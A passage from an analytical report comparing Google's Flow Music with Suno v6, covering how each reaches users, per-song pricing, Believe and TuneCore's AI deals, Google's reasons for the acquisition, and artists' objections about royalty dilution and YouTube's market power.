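Suno's latest release, v6, further weakens Roman's argument that conversation sets Google's platform apart. Users can ask for a gospel choir to sing the chorus, or change "love" to "light" in one line, without changing the rest of the song. They can also combine the vocals of one of their songs with the drums of another. Google has offered section editing since the spring, but Suno now advertises a similar feature to a far larger audience. Listeners also rated v6 above Lyria 3.5 in the blind test described earlier.

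The companies differ more in how they treat the software musicians already own. Suno built its own DAW and put uncapped downloads there, which encourages people to finish their songs on Suno. Google lets producers export instruments they make in Spaces for use in other companies' DAWs, and all Flow Music users can download their songs and the separate stems. Flow Music is more open for producers who want raw material to rework elsewhere, but someone who just wants the best-sounding finished song from a prompt has more reason to choose Suno.

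### Google's routes to users

The April rename to Flow Music was an easy way to introduce the platform to people who already used Flow, the video tool Google launched in May 2025. The change was partly cosmetic. In August, rgb.ir found that the old Riffusion address opened Flow Music, but a file listing the site's pages still pointed to ProducerAI's domain.

Google announced mobile apps for Flow and Flow Music at its I/O developer conference in May. Flow would come first to Android and Flow Music first to the iPhone, according to 9to5Google's *Google Flow AI video editing & music tools getting dedicated apps* (2026). When rgb.ir checked in August, Flow Music was still available only on the web, iPhone and iPad. The lack of an Android version is odd given that Google makes Android, though many musicians use Apple devices.

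Google's general AI subscriptions may bring in more people than either the name or the apps. AI Plus, Google's cheaper AI bundle, includes the same benefits as Flow Music's Starter plan. AI Pro includes Flow Music's Plus plan, and AI Ultra includes its Member plan. Someone who pays for Gemini or extra storage may therefore already be able to make 600 songs a month without having looked for a music generator, while Suno has to persuade each customer to pay for music alone.

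Lyria also reaches people who never open Flow Music. The Gemini app had more than 750 million users when Lyria 3 launched there, and YouTube offered the model through Dream Track, which makes soundtracks for short videos. An earlier version, Lyria 2, powered a YouTube tool that turns speech into song. Google Vids has its own music generator. *Gemini's Music Generator* compared Gemini's 750 million users with Suno's 2 million subscribers, but the figures aren't comparable because most people use Gemini for something other than music. Google has not published the share who make songs, but if it were one in a hundred in a given month, that would be 7.5 million people.

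These other outlets could also take users away from Flow Music. A YouTube creator who needs 30 seconds of background music can get it without learning another product, leaving Flow Music with the people who want to keep working on a song.

### What a song costs

Flow Music charges about five credits per generation, according to *FlowMusic API v1* (2026), the documentation of a third-party service that connects developers to the platform. Google's own estimate of 600 songs for 3,000 credits gives the same rate. For a Starter subscriber who pays monthly and uses every credit, a song costs

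$$\frac{\$8}{3{,}000} \times 5 \approx 1.3 \text{ cents}$$

The yearly prices below come from *Producer.ai Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a software directory listing checked on 5 November. The monthly prices date from June but are probably still current, because the yearly prices are exactly 25% lower, which matches the discount Google advertises.

| Plan | Monthly billing | Yearly billing, per month | Credits a month | Songs a month | Cost per song |
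|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Daily top-ups only | Not stated | Free |
| Starter | $8 | $6 | 3,000 | About 600 | 1.0–1.3 cents |
| Plus | $24 | $18 | 10,000 | About 2,000 | 0.9–1.2 cents |
| Member | $64 | $48 | 30,000 | About 6,000 | 0.8–1.1 cents |

Each generation can return two versions, so the price per recording may be half as much. But unused credits expire each month, and few people will use them all, because playing 600 three-minute songs takes 30 hours and playing a Member's 6,000 would take 300. A subscriber who makes 20 songs a month on the Starter plan pays 30 to 40 cents for each.

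Google charges developers 8 cents for a full song from Lyria 3 Pro through its API. At that rate, the Starter plan's 600 songs would cost $48, six times the plan's monthly price. Google must either expect subscribers to leave most of their credits unused or be willing to earn little from heavy users. It can afford low earnings from those users more easily than a startup can, because even Suno's $300 million in annual revenue would be less than 0.1% of Alphabet's.

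Before v6, Suno's Pro plan cost $8 a month with yearly billing and included up to 500 songs, according to Suno's *Start making music for free*. That is 1.6 cents a song, close to Google's price. The download cap matters much more to anyone who needs the files. If Suno has kept the $8 price, a Pro subscriber outside Studio pays at least 40 cents for each downloaded song. Flow Music doesn't appear to have a similar cap.

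Suno's free plan gave users 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, but prohibited commercial use. Google lists commercial rights as a benefit of its paid bundles, but its help pages on those bundles don't cover free users, so a musician would need to check the terms before releasing a song made on Google's free plan.

### Believe and TuneCore

Google reaches working musicians most directly through Believe, a French company that distributes and promotes independent artists and owns TuneCore. Forsgren announced the partnership on 6 May. Believe offers Flow Music to its artists, and Believe and TuneCore choose a group of them as ambassadors, who meet the product team every week. Forsgren wrote that the ambassadors could influence the platform's future, and that Google doesn't claim ownership of the original content people generate.

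TuneCore gives its artists bonus ProducerAI credits, which they claim through a banner on their release dashboard. The offer reaches people who already record and publish music. TuneCore doesn't state how many credits each artist gets, and neither company has published how many artists signed up.

On 30 April, six days before the Google announcement, Believe began blocking songs made on what it called "pirate studios", including Suno. Its founder, Denis Ladegaillerie, said AI platforms whose songs users can download "need to be properly licensed" and must pay artists fairly for training. Google had not disclosed what music Lyria was trained on, and Forsgren's announcement didn't mention paying artists for training. Believe's own contracts with YouTube may have satisfied it, but it has not explained why Lyria met its standard.

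TuneCore calls the arrangement an "exclusive partnership", but Believe had already licensed music to Udio and the audio company ElevenLabs. In September, Believe (2026) also announced a deal with Suno, whose new models will use participating artists' music. Musicians can distribute songs made with those models through TuneCore, so Google's advantage over Suno there lasted about four months.

### Why Google bought the platform

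Google's actions since February suggest that it wanted more than ProducerAI's team. Buyers of small startups often close the platform, but Google kept the service running and left Forsgren in a senior product role. The people who built ProducerAI's models may have been valuable too, but nobody outside Google knows whether they worked on Lyria 3.5.

The interface explains the acquisition better than the music model does, since Google replaced the model but kept the chat and Spaces, then added to them in April, May, July and October. At I/O, Google also gave its video tool an agent for planning projects and a feature for building small custom tools, both of which resemble what ProducerAI already had. Agents are common enough that Google may have developed these features independently, but the similarity suggests that the startup's approach suited Google's wider plans.

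Google has also used the platform to build relationships with artists, through Believe's ambassadors and the Flow Music Sessions residency. It already had such relationships before the deal, when Wyclef Jean used Lyria while developing music and other professionals tested Music AI Sandbox. The startup added a product that ordinary working musicians could use without an invitation, and a founder who could speak to them as a fellow musician.

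Gemini and YouTube already had far larger audiences than ProducerAI, so Google's need for an outlet for Lyria doesn't fully explain the acquisition. But people who spend an hour revising one song can show developers more of a model's faults than people who make a single birthday tune. That may be why Google released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music five weeks before bringing it to Gemini. Suno found its customers' data valuable enough to use in training v6. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it uses Flow Music's data in the same way.

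### Artists' objections

The day before Google announced the deal, Music Business Worldwide reported on "Say No to Suno", an open letter from a coalition of artists' representatives. The coalition called Suno a "brazen smash and grab" that filled streaming services with AI "slop" and diluted the money available to real artists. The dilution argument also applies to any other generator whose songs people can release, including Flow Music.

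Many streaming services divide a pool of money $R$ by share of plays. If an artist has $s$ plays, all human-made music has $S$ and AI music has $A$, the artist's music earns

$$R \times \frac{s}{S+A}$$

Ladegaillerie put AI music at less than 0.5% of all streams. If AI music takes 0.5% of streams, other music that would have earned $1,000 earns $995. At 3%, the top of the range Deezer has reported for its own service, it earns $970. The direct loss is small so far, and smaller where services withhold payment for fraudulent plays. It would grow if listeners came to accept AI songs, and it doesn't include the advertising or film work that musicians lose to generated music.

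The concern about competition applies particularly to Google, which hosts musicians' work on YouTube, recommends music to listeners, runs Content ID and sells a music generator. The independent musicians suing over Lyria call this "structural leverage". Musicians who avoid YouTube give up a large audience, and Google argues in court that uploading there grants it a royalty-free license broad enough to cover AI training. Suno now shares revenue with Warner and others for music that Google claims the right to use under terms artists accepted years ago. If the courts agree with Google, owning YouTube could give it a lasting cost advantage over every rival, although some of its private agreements may involve payment.

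The fear that YouTube will promote Google's own AI-generated songs over human ones has less support. YouTube would have a motive if it paid less in royalties for such songs, but no published evidence shows that it favors them. Outsiders would need data on YouTube's recommendations to settle the question.

Google's known replies are mainly about copyright, and its product announcements focus on filters and collaboration with artists. Neither addresses the objection that one company controls both the marketplace and a competing product.

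Musicians who use AI tools tend to defend them on practical grounds. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he turns rough ideas into demos with Suno, then finishes the songs with his producers. He thinks artists should help make AI good for music instead of "sitting on the sidelines complaining". He also lets fans remix his songs on Suno and hopes to earn money from the remixes eventually. Suno has promised products that pay artists who take part. Google has offered musicians credits, residencies and meetings with its product team, but it doesn't appear to have announced a way for them to earn money when others use their music in Flow Music.
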